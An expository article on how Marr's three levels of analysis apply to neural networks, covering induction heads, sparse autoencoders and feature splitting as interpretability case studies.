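# Computational, algorithmic and implementational levels of analysis for neural networks

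## Marr's three levels

A level of analysis is a kind of question one can ask about a system that processes information. For example, one can ask what problem a pocket calculator solves and why, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. A person may know one of these answers without knowing the others. David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave this distinction its best-known form in *Vision* (1982), published after his death. Psychologists and neuroscientists adopted it first, and researchers now also apply it to artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind language models.

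### From four levels to three

Marr began his career among people who hoped to explain the brain neuron by neuron. Physiologists of the 1950s and 1960s had found single cells that responded to very specific patterns. Certain cells in a frog's retina, for example, fire when a small dark disc moves to and fro, and Horace Barlow called them "bug detectors". Marr shared the excitement, and in 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum as a memory device for motor skills. He recalls in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), that the theory disappointed him because, even if correct, it would not help anyone program a mechanical arm. He had a similar objection to the "grandmother cell", an imaginary neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. Finding one would show that it exists, but not why a brain should have it or how to build it from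 simpler cells.

In the spring of 1976 Marr discussed levels of analysis with Tomaso Poggio, who had been studying how houseflies steer by sight. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recounts that they started from an earlier paper on the fly that separated cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the organism. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. The change matters because a computation, unlike a behaviour we observe, is the solution to a problem, and we can ask whether it is the right solution.

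The joint paper that came out of these talks, Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), an MIT memo published in 1977, describes four "nearly independent" levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithms for it, the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and the hardware. A working paper that Marr wrote alone that August, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), illustrates the scheme with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. Mathematicians can define the transform without mentioning any way of computing it. An engineer with digital memory, adders and multipliers will compute it with the fast Fourier transform, and an engineer with a laser and photographic plates will use a quite different algorithm. In this scheme, adders, multipliers and memories have their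 own level, above the transistors or neurons that compose them. *Vision* drops this separate level, leaving three.

Marr named his three levels computational theory, representation and algorithm, and hardware implementation, but most later writers call them the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. The computational level covers which mapping from one kind of information to another the system performs, and why that mapping is appropriate to the task. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its input and output, and the steps it uses to turn input into output. The implementational level covers how a physical medium realises those representations and steps.

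### The cash register

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register, which adds numbers. Addition maps a pair of numbers to a single number, such as (3, 4) to 7. Its properties don't depend on how the numbers are written: order and grouping make no difference, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that gives zero when added to it.

That leaves open why a shop should want addition and not, for instance, multiplication. Marr's answer lies in what people expect of a bill:

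1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something.
2. The order in which goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
3. Dividing the goods into two piles and paying for each separately does not affect the total.
4. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund leaves the total at zero.

These expectations match the properties of addition one for one, but strictly they do not define it uniquely, as Marr concludes they do. A register that cubed each price, summed the cubes and took the cube root would also obey all four rules, yet it would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. One more expectation is needed to exclude that register, for example that any number of one-penny sweets costs that number of pennies. With this repair, the argument works as Marr intended. Facts about shopping determine which function the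 machine should compute, regardless of how it works inside.

At the algorithmic level the designer must choose how to represent numbers. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some information explicit and the rest harder to extract. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, and binary whether it is a power of two. The choice of steps then depends on the notation. To add 37 and 25 in decimal, one starts at the right, adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, which gives 62. Binary addition works the same way, except that one carries whenever a column exceeds 1, so 100101 plus 11001 gives 111110, which is again sixty-two. Addition is awkward in Roman numerals, and multiplication is much worse.

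Even with a fixed notation, there is a choice of procedure. Counting up 25 steps from 37 also gives 62, only more slowly. Many algorithms can therefore compute the same function, and designers choose among them by other criteria, such as speed, tolerance of small errors in the data, or the machinery available.

The same algorithm can also run on different physical media. The carrying procedure can run on the toothed wheels of a mechanical register or the transistors of an electronic one, and a child who adds with a pencil, right to left, may be following it too. Marr also describes a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to run the standard algorithm that never loses at tic-tac-toe. Some algorithms suit a given medium better than others, though. Connections in a brain outnumber nerve cells by about ten thousand to one, while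 a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as logic gates, so algorithms that carry out many operations at once suit a brain better.

### "Why" as well as "what"

Marr's computational level covers both what function a system computes and why that function suits its task. For a cash register, it includes the shopping rules that make addition the right operation, as well as the fact that the machine adds. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that most commentators have left out the why. Their example is a group of brainstem cells that receives signals for the eye's velocity and sends out signals for its position. The cells compute the mathematical integral of their input. They compute an integral, rather than a product or an exponential, because the eye's position is itself the integral of its velocity, so any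 other operation would send the eye to the wrong place. Nobody could find this reason by examining the cells alone, because it depends on a fact about eyes.

Marr's research on stereoscopic vision shows how the levels can be separated in practice. To judge depth from two eyes, a visual system must work out which point in the left image corresponds to which point in the right one, and many pairings are possible. Marr and Poggio reduced the ambiguity by using two facts about the physical world, that a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and that surfaces are mostly smooth. These facts belong to the computational level, since many different algorithms can use them. Marr and Poggio published one such algorithm in 1976 and another in 1979. Experiments on human perception suggested that the brain uses the second rather than the first, and Marr notes that the computational theory stayed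 the same throughout. Such tests are possible because algorithms for the same function tend to fail in different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information from them.

Marr thought the computational level should guide research. He argued that the computations behind perception depend more on the problems to be solved than on the hardware that solves them, so an investigator who understands the problem will recognise the algorithm more readily than one who starts from the mechanism. He compared studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. The shapes of feathers and wings make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. Similarly, wiring can account for how a retinal cell responds, but the mathematics of filtering explains why it should respond to a round patch of the image with an opposing ring around it.

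Marr's advice has a weakness, which Bechtel and Shagrir illustrate with a calculator whose symbols nobody can read. An investigator who already knows that the device adds will find its algorithm much sooner, but somebody first has to find out that it adds. Marr relied on clues from the environment for this, and Bechtel and Shagrir think he was too optimistic that such clues are always apparent. Marr held that the levels are "coupled, but only loosely". Poggio later thought it was time to balance this claim of independence by stressing the links between the levels, and he also placed learning above the computational level.

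### A neural network in outline

An artificial neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Training sets the numbers called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network uses the weights to compute other numbers, called activations, for each input. A neuron, the smallest unit, multiplies the activations that reach it by weights, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. Neurons form layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier layers.

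Most language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from each token's list and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total, the sum of the original list and the output of every layer so far, the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns it into a score for every token that might come next.

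Layers of ordinary neurons alternate with attention layers, which consist of several attention heads running in parallel. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how strongly to draw on that token and each earlier one, mixes their information in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's residual stream. One set of weights determines which tokens a head draws from and another determines what information it moves, so researchers can study the two separately.

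Researchers also look for features and circuits inside a network. A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as a passage being in French. The article *Zoom In* identifies features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is thought to carry out one behaviour. *Zoom In* presents both ideas as speculative claims, and any given feature or circuit needs experimental evidence.

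The training objective is the quantity that training optimises. For a language model, this is at first how accurately it predicts the next token in a large body of text. The weights start out random. A program measures how much probability the network gave to the token that came next, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability, and repeats this a huge number of times.

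### Known arithmetic, unknown algorithm

The designer of a cash register can work down through Marr's levels in order, deciding that the machine must add, then choosing digits and a rule for carrying, then picking the parts. The developers of a neural network choose its architecture and training objective, and optimisation produces the weights. Nobody writes down the steps the finished network will use to answer a question. Poggio made the same observation about object recognition, noting that engineers who know how to make a machine learn a task can reproduce the ability without understanding which algorithms the machine ends up using.

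Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation for any input. No neuroscientist has this much access to a brain. But these calculations do not show what the activations represent, and without representations there is no algorithm in Marr's sense. Marr doubted that a person who recorded from single elements of a conventional computer could discern what any one of them was doing. He also complained that, with many artificial intelligence programs of his time, the only way to find out whether a program could handle a particular case was to run it. People who use large neural networks often have the same problem.

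*Visualizing Weights* (2021) likens a network's weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program, the low-level code a computer runs after software has translated what a programmer wrote. Elhage and colleagues make nearly the same comparison for their own work, which begins with transformers of at most two layers because large ones are so complex. The comparison conveys the labour involved, but it breaks down because a trained network never had source code. Someone reverse engineering a compiled program can hope to recover something like the original source, but someone looking for a network's algorithm cannot assume that a short one exists.

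## Where weights, activations, features and circuits fall among the levels

Finding a network's algorithm first requires deciding where the algorithmic level lies in a system made of weights and activations. Five papers published between 2020 and 2025 locate it differently. They apply the levels to different systems, and one paper can class a research method as algorithmic while another classes the same method as implementational.

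### Five ways to apply the levels

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, applied the levels to systems that learn. One of their examples is the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learns to play Atari video games. At the computational level, it has to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. At the algorithmic level, it uses Q-learning. It keeps an estimate of the future reward each action will bring and, after every move, shifts that estimate towards the reward it just received plus its best estimate for the next situation. Other learning rules could serve the same goal. The neural network that holds the estimates belongs to the implementational level, along with the optimiser and the store of past moves.

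Hamrick and Mohamed apply all three levels again to the part of the network that processes the screen. This part's task is to turn an image into a compact description that stays the same when an object moves sideways. The convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, is now the algorithm, and the chips are the implementation. So the same network can be the implementation in one analysis and the algorithm in another. Hamrick and Mohamed acknowledge that other classifications are possible, and they welcome disagreement because it brings assumptions into the open. For example, a critic who complains that DQN doesn't know what a paddle is might mean that its goal isn't defined in terms of objects, or that its network represents objects badly, and these complaints call for different replies.

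Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, object that this approach classifies the designers' decisions and leaves out what the finished network represents and which steps it performs. They want to apply the levels to the trained network itself, but they argue that the result will be trivial without some interpretation of the network's internals. The representations would be the lists of activations, and the algorithm would be the forward pass, the calculation of the output from the input.

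The result is trivial because every transformer with the same architecture performs the same sequence of operations, even if its weights are random. An account that names only those operations cannot explain why one network can translate French and another cannot. Adding the weights makes the procedure complete but still does not show what the activations represent. Davies and Khakzar therefore divide the work at the algorithmic level into finding what the activations represent and finding which operations the network performs on those representations. Research on features belongs to the first part and research on circuits to the second.

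Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, also analyse trained networks, but they match each level to a discipline that studies minds. The computational level draws on mathematical models of ideal behaviour, the algorithmic level on cognitive psychology, and the implementational level on neuroscience. They therefore study the algorithmic level through behavioural experiments. For instance, models that accept images easily find a target that stands out by one feature, but do worse when a combination of features defines the target and the number of distractors grows. Ku and colleagues infer that these models process many items in parallel and that the items' features interfere with each other.

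Some researchers place methods that examine a network's internals at the implementational level. These methods include circuit analysis, activation patching and sparse autoencoders. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation with another value, such as one recorded on a different input, and observes how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

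He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) instead put sparse autoencoders at the algorithmic level, along with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off the activations. Their implementational level covers attempts to locate a function in particular neurons or heads, and to damage those parts and see what fails. They list studies of which features make a target stand out in visual search among their computational-level methods, although they add that such findings constrain the possible algorithms. Ku and colleagues use nearly the same experiment at the algorithmic level.

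Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, use four levels, much as Marr and Poggio did in 1976. Their example is factual recall. The computational problem is to return an attribute for a given subject and relation, such as Paris for France and capital. A candidate algorithm raises the scores of attributes that go with the subject, with the relation, and with both together, then combines the scores and picks the attribute with the highest result. The level below the algorithm consists of primitives, the basic operations that make up a network's algorithms. The primitive in this example is a memory of paired vectors, where a key detects a pattern in the input and a value supplies the associated information. The implementational level specifies which layers hold these pairs.

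| Mapping | System | Computational level | Algorithmic level | Implementational level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and Mohamed | A learning system, such as DQN | Maximising reward | Q-learning | The network, the optimiser and the store of past moves |
| Davies and Khakzar | A trained network | The desired mapping from input to output | Features and circuits | The physical or software medium |
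| Ku and colleagues | A trained language model | Next-token prediction and ideal solutions | Processes inferred from behavioural experiments | Neurons, circuits, activation patching, sparse autoencoders |
| He and colleagues | A brain or a trained network | Behaviour and its purpose | Probes, sparse autoencoders, the geometry of activations | Functions located in neurons, heads and circuits |
| Vilas and colleagues | A capacity of a trained network | A formal definition of the capacity, and why the network has it | The steps, with primitives on a separate level below | The layers or other parts that realise the primitives |

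Some of this disagreement is harmless. A program learning to play Atari games and a finished language model are different systems, and each can have its own three levels as long as the author makes clear which one is under analysis. But the disagreement over sparse autoencoders arises because Ku and colleagues and He and colleagues assign whole methods to levels. A sparse autoencoder can show that a network distinguishes French from English text, which is a fact about representation. It also yields the weighted combination of neurons that carries the distinction, which is a fact about the medium. The method therefore belongs to neither level exclusively, but each claim based on it can be assigned a level.

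### The induction head

The induction head is one of the most closely studied parts of a language model. It is an attention head that raises the score of whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Elhage and colleagues found it in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then studied it in 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

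Their examples include the opening of a Harry Potter novel, in which the name Dursley keeps returning. Suppose that a network splits "Dursleys" into the tokens "Durs" and "leys", has already processed the name once, and has now reached "Durs" again. Two heads in different layers produce the prediction:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the residual stream of the token after it. The first "leys" now carries the information that "Durs" came before it.
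2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with the information that the first head left at every earlier position. The first "leys" matches, so the induction head draws on that position and raises the score of "leys" as the next token.

The second step depends on the output of the first, so an ordinary transformer with a single attention layer can't run this procedure. Induction heads never formed in the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained.

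The procedure also leads to characteristic mistakes. In the novel, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Once induction heads had formed, the networks did worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because they predicted "Dursley" again.

### Sorting the claims by level

The claim that an induction head favours B after a sequence A B … A is computational, because it describes a function from inputs to outputs. Olsson and colleagues tested it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics memorised in training can't help. They define an induction head as any head that, on this test, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's score. Researchers can measure the first condition as the average share of its attention, from 0 to 1, that a head places on the right earlier token. In eight small open models, according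 to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best heads averaged between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would average about 0.011.

The reason this function suits the task also belongs to the computational level. Text repeats names and phrases, so whatever followed a word last time is a good guess for what will follow it now. A network that makes this guess predicts the next token better, which training rewards. Nobody could find this reason in the mechanism alone, as with the brainstem cells that control the eye's position.

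Olsson and colleagues also propose a much broader computational claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In-context learning is a network's ability to improve at a task using its prompt, while its weights stay the same. The researchers measured it by comparing the network's loss, its penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from under 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4. A 0.4-nat gap means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window. For large models this evidence is only correlational, and Olsson and colleagues note that other mechanisms that combine several layers might have appeared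 at the same time.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they gave models prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and scored the head by how much this restored the right answer. They then ablated heads of each kind, removing the heads' specific contribution, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and measured how accurately each model performed a task after ten worked examples.

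Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the twelve models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both scores. But function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, so an experiment that removes induction heads may remove some function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and spared the top induction heads when they ablated function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it considerably.

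The result changed when Yin and Steinhardt measured the gap in loss instead. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of measure explains most of the conflict with earlier work. Researchers had used the name "in-context learning" for two different functions. This confusion was at the computational level, and studying the heads' weights more closely would not have resolved it.

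The two-step procedure is an algorithmic claim, and the random-token test cannot establish it because a different procedure also passes. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of such a procedure in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. An earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and copies their positions into the current token's residual stream. The induction head then shifts these positions forward by one and attends to the tokens there. The two procedures compute the same function by different steps, as carrying and counting do in Marr's example of addition.

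Evidence for the first procedure comes from the weights of small attention-only models. One set of an induction head's weights determines where the head draws from by comparing the current token with the token before each earlier position. Another set determines what the head moves, and it raises the score of the token the head draws on. Olsson and colleagues could read this from the weights without running the model, but they could not do the same for models that also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are layers of ordinary neurons.

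They also intervened in the architecture. An attention head decides where to draw from by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each token it might use. Olsson and colleagues replaced the key at position *j* with a blend of that key and the one before it:

$$k_j \;\rightarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number α separately for each head, and the function σ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. Every key can now carry information about the preceding token without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, as measured by the gap in loss, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This supports the idea that a single layer lacks only the shifted information. It also illustrates the difference between algorithm and implementation, because the one-layer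 model can shift and then match like the two-layer model, but its architecture does the shifting instead of an earlier head.

A claim about which heads in a network carry out an algorithm's steps is implementational, and the usual test is ablation. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. By their measure, almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models appeared to come from induction heads. They consider the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they did not ablate heads in their largest models. Ablating one part of a network shows only what the network loses without it, so if two heads do the same work, each may look unimportant.

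In the experiments in *Reading Without a Reader*, researchers removed the strongest induction head in each model, and separately the MLP in the same layer, and measured the effect on copying. Removing the MLP had at least as large an effect as removing the head. In a model with 70 million parameters, removing the MLP changed the copying score by 2.16, and removing the head changed it by 1.41. The head clearly contributes, but these results do not support a claim that copying happens mainly in attention heads. The size of both effects is uncertain because the researchers set the removed parts' outputs to zero, which can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Yin and Steinhardt substituted each head's average output to avoid this problem. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the pair of heads is sufficient for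 the behaviour in a two-layer model, but the mechanism is more complex in larger models with MLPs.

Locating a head doesn't establish its function either. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that met the random-token definition and also performed more abstract tasks. One tracked a sentence across its English, French and German versions. Another worked on lines that each contained a pair of words, such as a colour and an animal, followed by a number for that type of pair. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, often skipping lines that only shared a word. A head's function can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt saw many induction heads become function-vector heads, but none change in the opposite direction.

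### Whether a finding has one level

Interpretability findings usually combine claims at two or three levels. Ku and colleagues place the induction head under implementation, Vilas and colleagues place it under primitives, and Davies and Khakzar treat circuits in general as algorithmic. Each classification fits some of the claims about the head. Problems arise when researchers treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Vilas and colleagues criticise many studies for finding a component that causally affects some behaviour and treating its location as the explanation, without establishing what the component does. They point to research on factual recall, in which finding the layers that carry a fact did not reliably show researchers where to edit it.

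He et al. suggest that authors should state the level of their main claim, and give three examples about grammar. The computational claim is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. The algorithmic claim is that the model first finds the subject, then determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then chooses a matching verb. The implementational claim is that a certain set of neurons encodes the number of the subject.

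This last example is hard to sort because it says both which neurons are involved and what they encode. The first concerns the medium, and the second concerns representation, which belongs to Marr's algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the implementational and algorithmic levels. An author can often still split such a sentence into two claims and test them separately. A probe or a sparse autoencoder can indicate that the activations encode the number of the subject, and an intervention on those neurons can show whether the choice of verb depends on them.

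## Levels of analysis and sizes of parts

Every description of a network has a granularity, the size of the parts it mentions, from the whole model down to a single weight. Its level of analysis depends instead on which kind of question it answers, so a statement about neurons is not implementational just because neurons are small parts of the network. People confuse granularity with level because they call both "high" or "low", and because a machine's smallest parts are usually in its physical medium.

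### Parts inside parts

Craver (2015), in *Levels*, lists implementation, organisation, processing, realisation and size among the many things scientists call "levels", and warns that their resemblance makes it hard to see which features of one carry over to another. Bechtel and Shagrir distinguish levels of organisation, where a whole stands above the parts that compose it, from Marr's levels, which are different perspectives on the same mechanism.

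Craver's own account concerns the hierarchy of organisation. A mechanism consists of parts that interact to produce something the whole does, and each part may be a mechanism with smaller parts of its own. His example in *Levels of Mechanisms* has an animal's spatial memory at the top, which experimenters study by testing how well the animal solves mazes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from lower in such a hierarchy. An explanation of a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, but firing is itself produced by a mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels in the cell's membrane.

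Marr's levels do not nest in this way. A toothed wheel is part of a cash register, but carrying is not part of the function of addition, since a register could add by counting instead. In *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir explain that mechanisms relate parts to wholes, while implementation maps the states of an abstract computation to physical states in a way that preserves the computation's structure. A wheel is a smaller object than the register that contains it, but the digit 7 and a wheel standing at 7 are the same object under different descriptions.

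Some philosophers doubt that nature has levels of organisation. *Levels of Organization* argues that scientists could replace the idea with plainer notions such as scale and composition. Neural network research would lose little by this, because anyone can look up which weights belong to which head and which heads to which layer.

### Marr's questions at every size

McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, argued that moving from one of Marr's levels to the next combines two separate changes. One is a change of grain, in which we break a component into smaller components. The other is a change of context, in which we describe a part by its own local properties instead of its role in the larger system. In a carburettor, for example, an air valve above the fuel jets is a choke and a physically identical valve below them is a throttle, so nobody can tell which it is by examining the valve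 alone.

Two descriptions can have the same grain but differ in context. A processor runs machine language, which consists of raw numbers. Assembly language translates those numbers almost one for one into short names for what each is doing at that point in the program. The same number may be a command in one place and a quantity to add in another. The assembly version describes parts of the same size but also gives their functions.

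McClamrock adds that if Marr's three levels were layers of organisation, the theory would include the claim that a mind has exactly three layers, which he thinks is false. An ordinary computer already has more. We can describe it by its logic gates, its machine-language program, the program in a language such as Lisp that the machine code carries out, or the accounting task it performs. The number of layers in a system is an empirical matter. McClamrock proposes that at each layer we can ask about the procedure itself, what its parts contribute to the larger system, and how its basic steps are realised. These steps need not be realised physically. For example, a Lisp program treats "take the first item of this list" as a single step, which a machine-language program carries out.

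*Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, takes the same view of computers, but not of brains. We can ask what a part of a brain does and how, whatever its size, but whether it computes anything is a further question. Neural networks resemble computers because every part of a network, down to a single multiplication, maps numbers to numbers. Marr's questions therefore have answers for every part, although some may be uninteresting.

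### Copying from context, at three sizes

The grid below combines the two distinctions, using copying by induction heads as the example. Each row is a part of a different size, and each column is one of Marr's levels. The whole model is a small transformer with two attention layers, the head is its induction head, and the weight matrix computes that head's keys.

| Size of part | Computational | Algorithmic | Implementational |
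|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | After A B … A, make B more probable, because text repeats itself | Record beside each token which token preceded it; find the record that matches the current token; raise the score of the token beside it | A previous-token head in one layer, an induction head in a later layer, and the residual stream between them |
| Attention head | Raise the score of the token whose record matches the current token, because the records improve predictions only if a later part uses them | Compare the query with each key; turn the results into proportions; mix information from the tokens in those proportions | Weight matrices for queries, keys, values (the information to move) and output |
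| Weight matrix | Produce a key that identifies the preceding token, because the query has to match it | Extract the part of the residual stream that holds the record; express it in the form that queries use | A table of numbers in some number format, multiplied and added on a chip |

The implementational cell for the whole model lists the two heads, and the computational cell in the next row describes what one of them does. A head is part of the medium when we explain the model, but we can also explain it as a system with its own computational problem. The head's function, like the carburettor valve's, depends on its surroundings, because the same weights would not copy if no earlier head supplied the records.

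A new algorithm for the whole model changes what its parts must compute, and the grid also separates these changes, which a single list of levels would blur. If the model uses the position-shifting procedure that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2, the whole model's algorithmic cell changes but its computational cell stays the same. In the row below, the computational cell changes as well, because this head has to shift positions instead of matching tokens.

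### Three confusions between size and level

Researchers sometimes use "neuron-level" to mean "implementational". Ku and colleagues list neurons under implementation, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) places both multiplication by the weights and the hardware that performs it there. This is reasonable when the whole network is the system under analysis. But a neuron can also have a computational explanation, as in an example from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023).

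Suppose that the next token is A, B, C or D with equal probability, and that a different input feature indicates each one. The network has a single neuron, which either fires or does not. If it fires only on A's feature, the network predicts A perfectly but otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8 nats. If it fires on the features of both A and B, the network always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two unrelated features. This explains what one neuron computes and why, without reference to how its weights are stored or multiplied. Conversely, a statement about the number format used to run a model is implementational, even though it concerns the entire model.

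Coarser descriptions are also not necessarily more algorithmic. "Copying happens in the middle layers" mentions only large parts, but it is a claim about location and gives no representations or steps. Conversely, assembly language adds functions to a description without making the parts any bigger. Bechtel and Shagrir's examples of algorithmic explanation involve parts of very different sizes. One is a pair of genes that suppress each other and together act as a switch, which takes a strong signal to turn on and turns off only when the signal has fallen much lower. Another is a pattern of connections among whole brain regions that helps distant regions synchronise. In both cases the explanation lies in how the parts are organised, whatever the parts are.

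In 1985, psychologists argued over whether neural network models were algorithmic or implementational. Donald Broadbent held that the standard theories of cognitive psychology were algorithmic and that the models of James McClelland and David Rumelhart were merely implementational. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their own models were algorithmic. McClamrock thinks the dispute was pointless, since a network model can be an algorithm and also implement the basic steps of a coarser one.

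The last confusion is treating a finer list of features as a deeper explanation. It has mattered most in work on sparse autoencoders, where researchers choose how many features to list.

### Feature splitting

A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations, **x**, as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \;\approx\; \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

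Each dictionary entry has a direction **d**ᵢ and a strength *f*ᵢ. Training reduces the approximation error and penalises activity, which keeps most strengths at zero.

Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activations. The smallest dictionary had 512 entries and the largest 131,072. They compared entries that respond to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-entry dictionary had one entry specific to base64. The 4,096-entry dictionary had one that preferred letters, one that preferred digits, and one that responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The 16,384-entry dictionary had many more. They named this pattern "feature splitting". Entries can also merge as the dictionary grows, so the finer entries do not form a neat tree under the coarser ones.

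The split revealed that the digit entry raises the scores of base64 tokens in general, but those of digits much less. Bricken and colleagues traced this to the way software divides text into tokens. Two digits in a row usually become one token, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another. This is a computational explanation because it appeals to a fact about the text the network has to predict, and splitting the digit entry again would not have supplied it.

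Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that a smaller one summarises them. If so, the exact size of the dictionary would matter little. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller ones). They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

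Inserting entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one tested whether the smaller one was complete. An entry that improved the approximation carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. Entries pointing in directions unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the approximation. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. Smaller dictionaries therefore leave some things out and describe others more coarsely.

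Larger dictionaries have the opposite fault. Leask and colleagues give the example of objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe any object using two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so it needs only one entry per object, such as "blue square". The penalty on activity favours the nine-entry dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

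Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to approximate each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. A language model given descriptions of a direction's entries picked the original direction from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what the large dictionary contains is not a simple combination of these entries. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. They studied two fairly small models and no very large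 dictionaries.

Two papers suggest that splitting is partly a product of the method. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies, so finding separate entries for different kinds of base64 does not show that the network lacks a general representation of base64. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that researchers choose the size of the dictionary, while the number of features in the network is a separate, unknown quantity.

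*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a test of sparse autoencoders on artificial data generated from a known dictionary, in which some features occurred only together with others. Across 200 fits with a range of settings, the autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary and few of the learned directions matched the true ones. The 200 fits covered only 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings under the main protocol, though a quicker protocol covered all 165. Even so, accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the features that produced the data.

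### Whether any size is privileged

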